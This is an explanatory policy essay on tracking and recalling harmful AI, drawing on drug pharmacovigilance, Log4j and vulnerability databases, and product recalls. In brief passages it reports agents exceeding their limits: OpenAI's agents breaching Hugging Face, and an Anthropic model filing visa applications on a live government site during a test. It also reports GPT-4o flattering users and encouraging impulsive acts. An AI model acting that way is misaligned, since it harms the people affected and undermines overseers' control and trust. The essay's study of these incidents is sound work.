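The reporting system can still work fast. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants, a difference that chance could easily explain.

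By early July 1999 the American reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception. Children had received about 1.5 million doses by then, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. Only 11 of the reported cases had occurred within that week. Taken at face value, the reports suggested that the vaccine was harmless. But if the system was catching half of all cases, the 11 reports represented 22 cases, and if it was catching 6 percent, they represented more than 180.

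In mid-July 1999 the CDC advised doctors to stop giving RotaShield while it investigated. Its researchers compared 429 infants who had developed intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found that the condition was more than 20 times as likely between 3 and 14 days after a first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, less than 14 months after it was licensed. Publicity had meanwhile brought the total to around a hundred reports, and a later analysis estimated that about half of all cases were reported to the system, a much higher share than usual.

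RotaShield was an easy case because intussusception is rare and unmistakable, it followed the vaccine within days, and the CDC knew roughly how many doses doctors had given. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common in older patients that a doctor had little reason to blame a pill. Merck stopped selling the drug in September 2004 because of one of its own trials, with about 2,600 patients, in which 46 people on the drug and 26 on a placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. A study led by an FDA scientist later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

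### Sentinel

In 2007, in response to cases like Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that looks for harm without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and became a full programme in 2016. Insurers and hospital groups keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same program, and each one runs it and returns only totals. These totals include the number of people who took the drug and did not fall ill, which spontaneous reports don't provide.

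An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010. In 2011 the agency received 3,781 serious American reports about it, including 542 deaths, compared with 1,106 reports about warfarin, which doctors had used for half a century and far more people took. When the FDA looked at the pilot's records, new users of dabigatran had brain haemorrhages at a third of the rate of new users of warfarin (0.8 against 2.4 per 100,000 days of use) and gut haemorrhages at about half the rate (1.6 against 3.5). Bleeding was a well-known effect of warfarin, so doctors seldom reported it, but they were more likely to report bleeding on a new drug.

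The reports were partly right, though. That first comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older Americans did, and it confirmed that dabigatran caused fewer brain haemorrhages but found 28 percent more bleeding in the gut.

### Reporting schemes for AI

In 2024 Alan Balendran and colleagues proposed adapting the methods used to monitor drug safety for AI. Their paper, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, focused mainly on healthcare and offered ideas for others to develop. No country has yet built a general reporting system of this type for AI.

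*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing reporting schemes, in areas including drug safety, aviation and cyberattacks, and proposes a more detailed design. The main AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and everyone else could report anything else voluntarily. The paper recommends starting narrow because broad duties flood an agency with trivial reports and make the serious ones harder to find. Reports about AI in a medical device would go to the FDA, and reports about aircraft to the aviation system, so no new agency would be needed for each.

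Reporting of diffuse harms then depends entirely on the voluntary part of the system. A café whose AI gives a wrong answer about sesame, for example, would not have to report it and has good reason to keep quiet. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting people who report promptly and honestly, as American aviation does. Pilots who report to a scheme run by NASA get immunity from some penalties, including suspension of their licences. Gailmard and colleagues also concede that a count of reports can't show how large a risk is unless someone knows how much people use the system, and that people can report a problem only if they recognise it.

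European law comes closest to a broad duty to report harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that the deadline for reporting is 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest, and that near misses do not count as serious incidents.

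The duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to the café's agent. Providers of the largest general-purpose models report under a separate article, which the draft guidance does not cover, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date. Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules, so routine reports are unlikely before December 2027.

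Even then, the reports may never be collected in one place. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that some will go to national authorities and others to the EU's AI Office, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. If a regulator in Lisbon held two reports about a model and a regulator in Warsaw held a third, neither would have the minimum of three that Evans and colleagues set for drugs.

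American rules focus on the few developers of the most advanced models. California's law, with its 15-day deadline, did not cover the most famous incident of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. State officials decided that it fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, though OpenAI did notify the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses, and incidents during training and internal use. In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these affected the EU, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

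In October, after one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website during a test, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force then put an official in charge of designing a federal reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

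Systems for reporting harm work poorly for open-weight models, since their makers do not see what happens to the copies. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue that every company in the chain that deploys a model should report. They also want cheaper ways to report, because they think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

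### What the public databases count

For now, the main public record of harm from AI is news stories. Volunteers and the public have contributed to the AI Incident Database for several years, and its incident numbers have reached about 1,700. The FDA's old databases received that many reports in under three hours. The OECD's monitor collects news reports of harm. MIT researchers use a language model to rate the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, these ratings miss harms that build up over many events because each rating covers a single incident.

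News coverage also determines what gets into incident databases. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the OECD's monitor had 8 entries on chatbots and suicidal thoughts for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Most were duplicates, lawsuits over the same deaths or general stories about the problem. Removing these left one case in 2024 and three in 2025. An official who plotted the raw entries would have seen a nearly tenfold rise that came mostly from press coverage.

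They then tried to estimate the total number of conversations, which the database does not record. Using OpenAI's published shares, user numbers and each company's part of web traffic, they estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots answered badly in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad answers rose by two thirds, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60 to 33 percent.

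| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations answered badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share answered badly | 60 percent | 33 percent |

The absolute numbers are uncertain. They depend on the assumption that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT, and on failure rates that OpenAI measured on especially difficult conversations, which probably makes all the totals too high. The direction of change is more reliable, since the same errors affect both years. Even so, the paper's simulation gave only a 59 percent chance that the risk per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 32 percent chance that the data could not support any conclusion.

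*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests sorting each type of harm into phases, as epidemiologists do with outbreaks, from rare emergence through rapid expansion to a steady presence. A regulator could tighten supervision when a harm moves into a worse phase. This also needs better data on how much people use AI and when each incident happened.

The databases also disagree on what to count. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, but the OECD's definition of an incident excludes them. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether one model's failure across many deployments should count as one incident or many, a question that matters more for diffuse harm. Drug reporting has settled this by treating each patient as a case and grouping reports by product. If a bad update made the agents at 1,400 cafés omit sesame from allergen information, a database could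 reasonably enter it once or 1,400 times. Comparing it with another fault would require a record of both the model and the number of cafés.

### Companion chatbots

Lawmakers have moved fastest on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on them. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and the other nine would start in 2027. The laws typically require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, to protect minors and to have a procedure for users in crisis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states that year.

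California's SB 243 passed in 2025. From July 2027, it requires chatbot operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. This would be the first regular official count related to chatbots and mental health, but it covers companies' responses rather than injuries to users. A company that looked hard for distress would report more referrals than one that ignored it, so readers who saw only the totals might think the careful company more dangerous. Reporting the number of active users and the number of conversations flagged by the company's classifier would make the totals easier to interpret.

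Someone also has to follow up the cases. OpenAI's small group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Most of the laws cover only chatbots with human-like traits, and technology companies have lobbied for wording that would exempt some of their main products, as McQue (2026) describes in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. People confide in general assistants too, so exempting these could leave out most of the relevant conversations.

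### What a drug report has that a complaint about AI lacks

A drug report names a product, often down to the batch, and the tablets in that batch are alike. A complaint that "the chatbot told me it was safe" does not identify a product, because the provider may have recently changed the model and the café using it may have added its own instructions and menu. A version identifier could serve much the same purpose as a batch number if the provider attached one to every reply, along with a code that the user could copy into a complaint. A regulator could then calculate the proportional reporting ratio for each version of a model. If 20 of 400 reports about a new version concerned dangerous medical advice, compared with 50 of 5,000 for earlier versions, the ratio would be 5 (5% divided by 1%), and the provider could go back to the old version while it investigated. Someone who runs a modified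 copy of an open-weight model may not know which version to report.

The CDC could compare the week after a dose of the RotaShield vaccine with other weeks, but no one can say what counts as a dose of conversation with an AI. The provider can count messages, hours and days since a person started, which may be enough to detect a sudden harm such as bad advice about a fever. The slow shift in judgment that Li and colleagues worry about has no obvious starting point, and users are unlikely to report a change they have not noticed.

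An investigator who has the same version of the AI and the full conversation can rerun it a thousand times and count the bad answers, whereas a doctor can't give a patient the same pill a thousand times to see how often it causes jaundice. Rerunning the conversation could show within an afternoon whether a complaint was a fluke. This works only if the provider has kept the old version and the log, and the user agrees to hand over the conversation. GovAI asks lawmakers to specify which data developers of the most advanced models must preserve, and the same rule would help with ordinary complaints.

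Doctors and pharmacists know what an unusual illness looks like, yet they still miss or ignore most drug reactions. The father with the feverish child may never learn that the chatbot's advice was wrong unless a doctor tells him, so clinicians are the obvious place to start collecting reports. A doctor who sees a child brought in too late could ask whether the parents had consulted a chatbot, as doctors ask about medicines. Banks could ask the same of customers who have lost money to a scam, and allergy clinics could ask patients whether they had checked a menu with a chatbot. Companies' software alone would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38 percent of incidents before any automated monitor did, and those were technical faults, which software can detect much more easily than a sick child.

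A report button in every app would bring in far more complaints than clinicians could submit, but most would be about rude or useless answers. These would overwhelm the people who read the reports. They would also shrink the share of reports about dangerous advice and hide patterns in those reports. Overload is already a problem for the databases that track software flaws. Separate forms for injuries and general complaints would help, as would a short list of fixed categories.

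Sentinel can search millions of medical records for a haemorrhage because diagnoses are coded. Injuries that follow bad advice from AI often have codes too, such as the one for a severe allergic reaction, but the record does not show that AI was involved. Health services could add a code for AI involvement, as they have for falls and traffic accidents. Studies like Sentinel's would still need to know which patients had used a chatbot without being harmed, and linking medical records to chat accounts would be a serious intrusion. Surveys could provide a rough estimate of chatbot use without that link. Some harms from AI, such as the unfair rejection of a job applicant, never produce a medical record.

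Spontaneous reporting detects harm better as use grows, if someone pools the reports. Suppose a model seriously injures one user in a million each week, and 6 percent of injuries are reported, the median rate in drug studies. With 1.2 billion weekly users, there would be 1,200 injuries and 72 reports a week, enough to see a pattern within days. If the same people used the model through 10,000 separate apps, and each app's maker kept its complaints to itself, a typical maker would receive one report every 32 months.

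## Component records, vulnerability databases and recalls

Even if someone pooled the complaints from those 10,000 apps and traced the injuries to one version of one model, they would still have to find out which apps contain that version and get each one changed. Software security has dealt with the same problem for decades.

### Tracing a flaw through thousands of products

Anyone who finds a flaw can report it to a company or research group authorised to issue public identifiers. The non-profit MITRE runs the identifier programme, and the US government sponsors it. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a flaw that qualifies gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and a short description of the fault and the code it affects. The entry usually reaches NIST's National Vulnerability Database within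 an hour. Analysts there can then add a severity score, the type of weakness, and the affected products and versions under standard names that a computer can look up.

A company can compare those names with its software bills of materials, the machine-readable lists of the components inside each program it uses. US government guidance from 2021 asks for the supplier, name and version of each component, any other identifiers, which components depend on which others, who compiled the list and when. A hospital that has these lists can search all its programs for one component in minutes instead of having to write to every vendor.

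The component's authors then release a corrected version, the makers of each product build it in, and their customers install the update. Some products drop out at every stage. If 80 percent of products had complete lists, 90 percent of those matched correctly, 95 percent of those had a fix and owners installed 70 percent of the fixes, the share repaired would be

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.48

Fewer than half of the products would be safe, although no single stage went badly.

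### Log4j

Log4j is a free component that records events for programs written in Java. In December 2021 the public learned that if a program recorded a message containing a certain pattern and an internet address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it. An attacker only had to type the pattern somewhere the program would record it, such as a login box. ITPro's *Log4j* reports nearly a million attempts to exploit the flaw, known as Log4Shell, in the first three days.

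The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix almost immediately, and three more versions that month as people found further flaws. But they had no list of who used it. Google researchers counted more than 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java components. In a broader first count, about four in five affected packages used Log4j only through another component, sometimes several layers down, so many programmers did not know that their product contained it. A US government review board found in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

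Most of the data on what happened next comes from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing components. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported Sonatype's figures from early 2022, and SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reported those from 2022 and 2024. Sonatype's infographic *Log4j in 2025* (2025) gives a total of 299,643,258 downloads for 2025, of which some 40 million contained the flaw. Two other security companies, Contrast Security and Veracode, looked at programs instead of downloads. Contrast Security's figure is in ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, and Veracode's is in ITPro's earlier article.

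| When | What the company counted | Share with vulnerable versions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Log4j downloads (Sonatype) | Nearly half |
| Later in 2022 | Log4j downloads (Sonatype) | 40 percent |
| Late 2023 | Programs containing Log4j (Veracode) | 2.8 percent |
| Late 2024 | Log4j downloads (Sonatype) | 13 percent |
| Late 2024 | Java programs (Contrast Security) | 12 percent |
| 2025 | Log4j downloads (Sonatype) | 13 percent |

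Downloads are an imperfect measure because automated systems fetch the same component each time they rebuild a program. A modest number of neglected projects could account for millions of downloads, while an old program that nobody rebuilds adds none. Veracode's figure is low partly because it covers only the original flaw. Another 32 percent of the programs it examined used a generation of Log4j that the maintainers had abandoned in 2015 and that has other unrepaired flaws.

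Still, Sonatype's series measures the same thing each time, and the vulnerable share has stopped falling. It fell from 40 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, or by a little over 40 percent a year. At that pace it would have reached about 7 percent in 2025, but it stayed at 13. The share also ranged by country from 8 percent in Brazil and France to 29 percent in India, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*.

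Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* found that about 95 percent of the vulnerable components people downloaded already had a safer version, and only about 0.5 percent had no fix. A shortage of fixes therefore does not explain why people download vulnerable components. Some companies don't know what their software contains, and a bill of materials would help them. Others know and do nothing, perhaps because an update might break a working program. The download figures don't show how many companies are in each group.

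### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

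The duty applies to anyone who sells such products in the EU, including products already on the market. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that a manufacturer must report a flaw in someone else's component once it confirms that its own product is affected. If another flaw like Log4Shell appeared, these reports could give European authorities much of the list of users that Log4j's maintainers lacked. Organisations that support open-source software, which the Act calls stewards, must start reporting on 11 December 2027.

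Manufacturers report through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives each report and passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The site was not ready at the end of June and opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). The first version had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of the problem. The deadlines run from that moment, so an official could not tell from the form whether a report was late.

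Companies also have to enter each report by hand because the site doesn't accept automated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It won't accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, until a later version. ENISA upgraded the site on 4 November.

It is too early to judge the results. The day before the duty began, Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry association, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. By December, the German government's first review had found that the reporting process was working but had also found gaps in testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency will publish a first report on trends within 24 months of the start,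 or by September 2028.

From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to compile a bill of materials, but the bill need only cover the components a product uses directly. A list that met this minimum would have missed Log4j in most of the packages Google counted. The reporting duty would also not help with many of the everyday harms AI can cause. If a café's agent left sesame off a list of allergens, customers would be in danger even though no attacker had exploited anything.

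### The database that could not keep up

On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that its analysts would no longer try to examine every flaw in the National Vulnerability Database. It said that submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. (The number of flaws published rose from about 18,300 in 2020 to 48,171 in 2025, which is 2.63 times as many but an increase of 163 percent, so NIST may have mistaken the ratio for the increase.) The analysts had worked through nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog that had been building since early 2024 was still growing.

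NIST now gives priority to flaws in three categories:

- flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which it aims to analyse within one business day of their joining a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, which a 2021 executive order defines by what the software can do, such as run with special privileges or control access to data.

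The last category includes operating systems and login systems, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026).

Everything else stays in the database with the label "lowest priority". NIST also set aside the backlog of entries from before 1 March 2026. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the submitter has supplied one, and it re-examines an altered entry only if it knows the change matters. Anyone can email to ask NIST to analyse an entry, and it will do so as resources allow.

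The most serious loss is the list of affected products, because security software uses it to match a flaw to the programs on a computer. Without one, a flaw in restaurant booking software may appear in the database only as a paragraph that someone has to read. NIST accepts that such flaws may seriously damage the systems they affect, but reasons that they generally pose less systemic risk. This is a sensible way to allocate analysts' time, but small businesses with unusual software lose the most, and they are the least likely to have staff who read the entries. Log4Shell would have qualified for priority under the new rule, both because attackers were already exploiting it and because the federal government used software containing it.

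The volume has since grown faster than expected. In April, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) cited a forecast by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, a network equipment company, of 70,135 new flaws for the year. The total passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). If NIST's analysts analyzed 42,000 entries again, at least 58 percent of the year's entries would go without analysis.

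AI adds to the workload by helping researchers find real flaws and by inventing false ones. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog checked 55 entries from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them, which had still reached the official database. NIST has asked the public how to modernise the database, and the government has started an AI-powered clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

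Other organisations can do some of the analysis. The organisation that issues an identifier can supply the product names, and Google's OSV database records flaws in open-source packages by exact name and version, so a computer can match them without NIST's help. An office collecting reports about AI could save staff time in the same way if each report included a model version and a product name.

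### Bills of materials for AI

An ordinary bill of materials for the café's agent might list a web library and a payment module, but it would omit the model that writes the answers, the data used to train it, and the instructions and menu the café added. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for these lists, now have fields for models and datasets. A full record would name the base model and its version, any later training and its data, the filters that check the agent's answers, and the tools the agent can use.

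The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data and give technical documentation to companies that build on the model. Outsiders still know little about which organisations use which models. Cen and colleagues describe the relationships between organisations in the AI supply chain as poorly documented. Their map links companies rather than components, so it can show that a vendor has a deal with OpenAI but not which version of which model the vendor's product uses.

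Models can retain a dataset's faults after the dataset is withdrawn. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion links to captioned pictures. Its publisher withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version eight months later. But companies had already used it to train models, including one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and people had downloaded those models. Anyone tracing the problem further needed a record of which models had used the data and which other models people had built from them.

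A bill of materials is also less informative for AI than for ordinary software. A product that includes a faulty version of Log4j contains the faulty code, although it may not use it. Further training may remove a parent model's fault, leave it in place or make it worse, and only a test will show which. An investigator can still use the bill of materials to identify which models to test.

### Version numbers, registries and agent identifiers

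A component record is of little use if the names in it are vague. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the name GPT-4o. A user's complaint about "GPT-4o" could therefore refer to any of several models that behaved differently. Businesses that connect directly to a provider's models can often choose a dated version.

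Anyone who downloads a model can calculate its hash, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Identical copies have the same hash, but changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. A regulator with the hash of a faulty model could therefore find exact copies but would miss every modified version. To find those too, it would need everyone who modifies a model to record which model they started from, and the sites that distribute models mostly leave this to the uploader.

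Governments have begun to keep registers of AI systems. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to enter them in an EU database before putting them on the market. China requires companies to register public generative AI services, and had more than 300 on its list by the spring of 2025. A register works well for a few hundred services whose providers want to stay in business. It would work badly for millions of café agents, whose owners would have to update their entries each time they changed a supplier. A cheaper register would list the models and let each model's provider keep the list of its business customers, which it already needs for billing.

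Agents raise a further difficulty because they act on other people's systems. If an agent floods a restaurant with false bookings, the restaurant may not know whom to contact to stop it. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual instances of AI systems their own identifiers, much as an aircraft has a registration as well as a model number. The restaurant could then look up who is responsible for the agent, and an investigator could find others of the same type. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most justified for agents that can do a lot of damage, for instance by moving money or contacting people.

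Some of the technology for identifying agents exists. Since 2025 the internet company Cloudflare has promoted a method by which an agent signs its requests to websites with a cryptographic key, so that a site can verify which operator sent them. The signature doesn't prove that the agent behaves well, and a criminal would leave it out. Identifiers therefore help most with honest operators whose agents malfunction, unless websites start to refuse agents that lack them. That would also shut out harmless programs that people write at home.

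### An attack through a shared AI component

In March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a free component that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. The altered versions searched a computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. The attackers had apparently gained the ability to publish by tampering with a security scanner that the project used. A developer noticed because an error in the malicious code crashed a computer. An add-on to a coding tool had installed LiteLLM without the developer choosing it.

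The site that distributes Python components removed the altered versions within hours. This protected anyone who had not yet installed them, but everyone else had to replace every password and key the component could have reached. A company with thousands of computers could have used a bill of materials to find which of them had one of the two versions, and so which keys to replace, though the bill of materials could not have prevented the theft.

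The attack also complicates the advice to update quickly that follows from Log4j. Companies that were slow to update Log4j stayed exposed for years, but with LiteLLM, the companies that installed the newest version at once had their passwords stolen. Some security teams now wait a few days before installing routine updates, with exceptions for urgent repairs. Waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem in that time.

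### How OpenAI withdrew an update in four days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The update reached all users on Friday the 25th. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

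The recall was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, but it came only after the company's checks had failed. The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

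People seldom complain about a fault that pleases them, so reports of harm would have been a poor safeguard here. The flattery was also obvious enough to notice over a weekend. A provider could recall a hosted model with a subtler fault within a day of deciding to, but the harm would continue until someone found the fault.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, warn people about the old one and ask websites to delete it, but cannot change the copies already on other people's machines. After the GPT-4o episode, the Marketing AI Institute quoted Roetzer as saying, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

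Log4j is probably a favorable case for voluntary repairs. The flaw was famous, the fix was free, and a programmer could often install it by changing a version number. Replacing a model is harder. A company that has trained a downloaded model further on its own documents has changed the model's parameters, so it can't just swap in the corrected original. It has to repeat the training on the corrected version and check that the result still does the job. Someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to switch to a safer one.

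If a million people use a model that injures one user in 10,000 each week, it injures 100 people a week. If a provider hosts the model and withdraws it after five days, about 70 people are hurt. If everyone instead runs a downloaded copy and, as with Log4j downloads, 13 percent still use the faulty version years after its maker releases a correction, it injures 13 people a week, or about 680 a year.

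Recalls of physical goods show how much it helps to know who the owners are. American carmakers can find them through vehicle registrations, and owners bring in roughly two thirds of recalled cars for repair. Makers of toys and household appliances seldom know who bought them. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that 6 percent of recalled products in customers' hands had been corrected. Price must explain some of that gap, since people will throw out a cheap toaster rather than arrange a repair. Some publishers of open-weight models ask for a name before a download, but anyone who downloads the file can then pass it on.

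### What a central recall costs

A provider that can repair every copy at once can also break them all, as CrowdStrike did. Even a justified recall changes products that were working. When OpenAI rolled back its April update to remove the flattery, it also lost changes meant to improve the use of memory and more recent data.

Small differences between versions can matter a great deal to a business. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52 percent in the March 2023 version to 10 percent in the June version, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A program that ran the answers automatically would stop working, though a person would hardly notice the marks. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many ordinary users protested that the company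 restored the old model for paying customers within days.

A simple calculation shows when a recall for everyone is worthwhile. Suppose an update is worth b dollars a day to each deployment, but in a share a of deployments it also causes harm worth h dollars a day. Across all deployments, recalling the update does more good than damage only if

ah > b

If an update is worth 20 cents a day to each deployment but harms one deployment in 1,000 by $500 a day, the average harm is 50 cents a day and the provider should recall the update. If the harm is $100 a day, the average is 10 cents, and a general recall would cost users twice as much as it saved. The provider would then do better to withdraw the update only from the deployments it harms, which is worthwhile whenever the harm to a deployment is greater than the benefit.

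This treats injuries as money, which is a poor way to decide about allergic reactions, but it shows why a record of deployments is useful. A provider that knew which 1,000 of its million customers used the model to answer questions about allergens could return them to the old version the same day and leave the rest alone. Without that record, it has to choose between recalling the update for everyone and leaving the dangerous version in the cafés.

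Customers who choose a fixed, dated version avoid sudden changes, but they share some of Log4j's problem, because a fault in that version stays with them until they switch. Providers can limit this by announcing a date when each old version will stop working. A café owner who has never heard of model versions will probably miss the announcement, so the company that sold the café its agent has to switch versions for them.

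## Control at model providers, cloud hosts and app stores

The café needs to move to a safer version of its agent, but the owner is the person least likely to do it. Before the agent's answers reach a customer, they pass through a few much larger companies, such as the firm that trained the model, the cloud company whose computers run it, and possibly an app store. These companies are intermediaries, meaning bodies through which many scattered uses must pass. If a regulator can get one intermediary to change what it supplies, the change reaches every café that depends on it without an inspector visiting any of them.

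### Changing the product at the factory

Environmental regulators had some of their clearest successes this way. From the mid-1970s, most new American cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined their catalytic converters. Some drivers bought leaded petrol anyway because it was cheaper, and nobody could watch every pump. The EPA also limited how much lead refineries could add. In 1985 it began cutting that limit, from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 by January 1986, and leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters, though manufacturers also stopped sealing food cans with lead in that period.

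The 1987 Montreal Protocol did something similar for CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. Governments limited production by a small number of chemical companies and did not regulate refrigerator owners. The limits did not affect refrigerators that people already owned, which kept leaking. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were making it illegally. The limits worked only while no new factories opened without regulators' knowledge.

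The best measurements come from restrictions on phosphate detergents. Phosphorus feeds algae, which can use up a lake's oxygen when they die and rot. Litke (1999), in *Review of Phosphorus Control Measures in the United States*, attributes the increase in phosphorus since 1950 to fertiliser, manure and laundry detergent. In the mid to late 1980s, the governments around Chesapeake Bay restricted phosphorus in detergents to trace amounts. According to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *The Phosphorus Detergent Ban*, phosphorus concentrations in the sewage reaching treatment plants fell by 25 to 30 percent. The ban cost consumers nothing and often saved the plants money. The bay received 6 million pounds less phosphorus a year in 1996 than in 1985, but the programme does not say how much of that reduction came from the ban.

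Reducing the phosphorus in sewage does not always make a lake cleaner. *Detergent phosphate bans and eutrophication*, a paper from the mid-1980s, argued that a ban would change the total phosphorus reaching most bodies of water by no more than 20 percent. Phosphorus from fertiliser and manure reached them by routes other than sewage.

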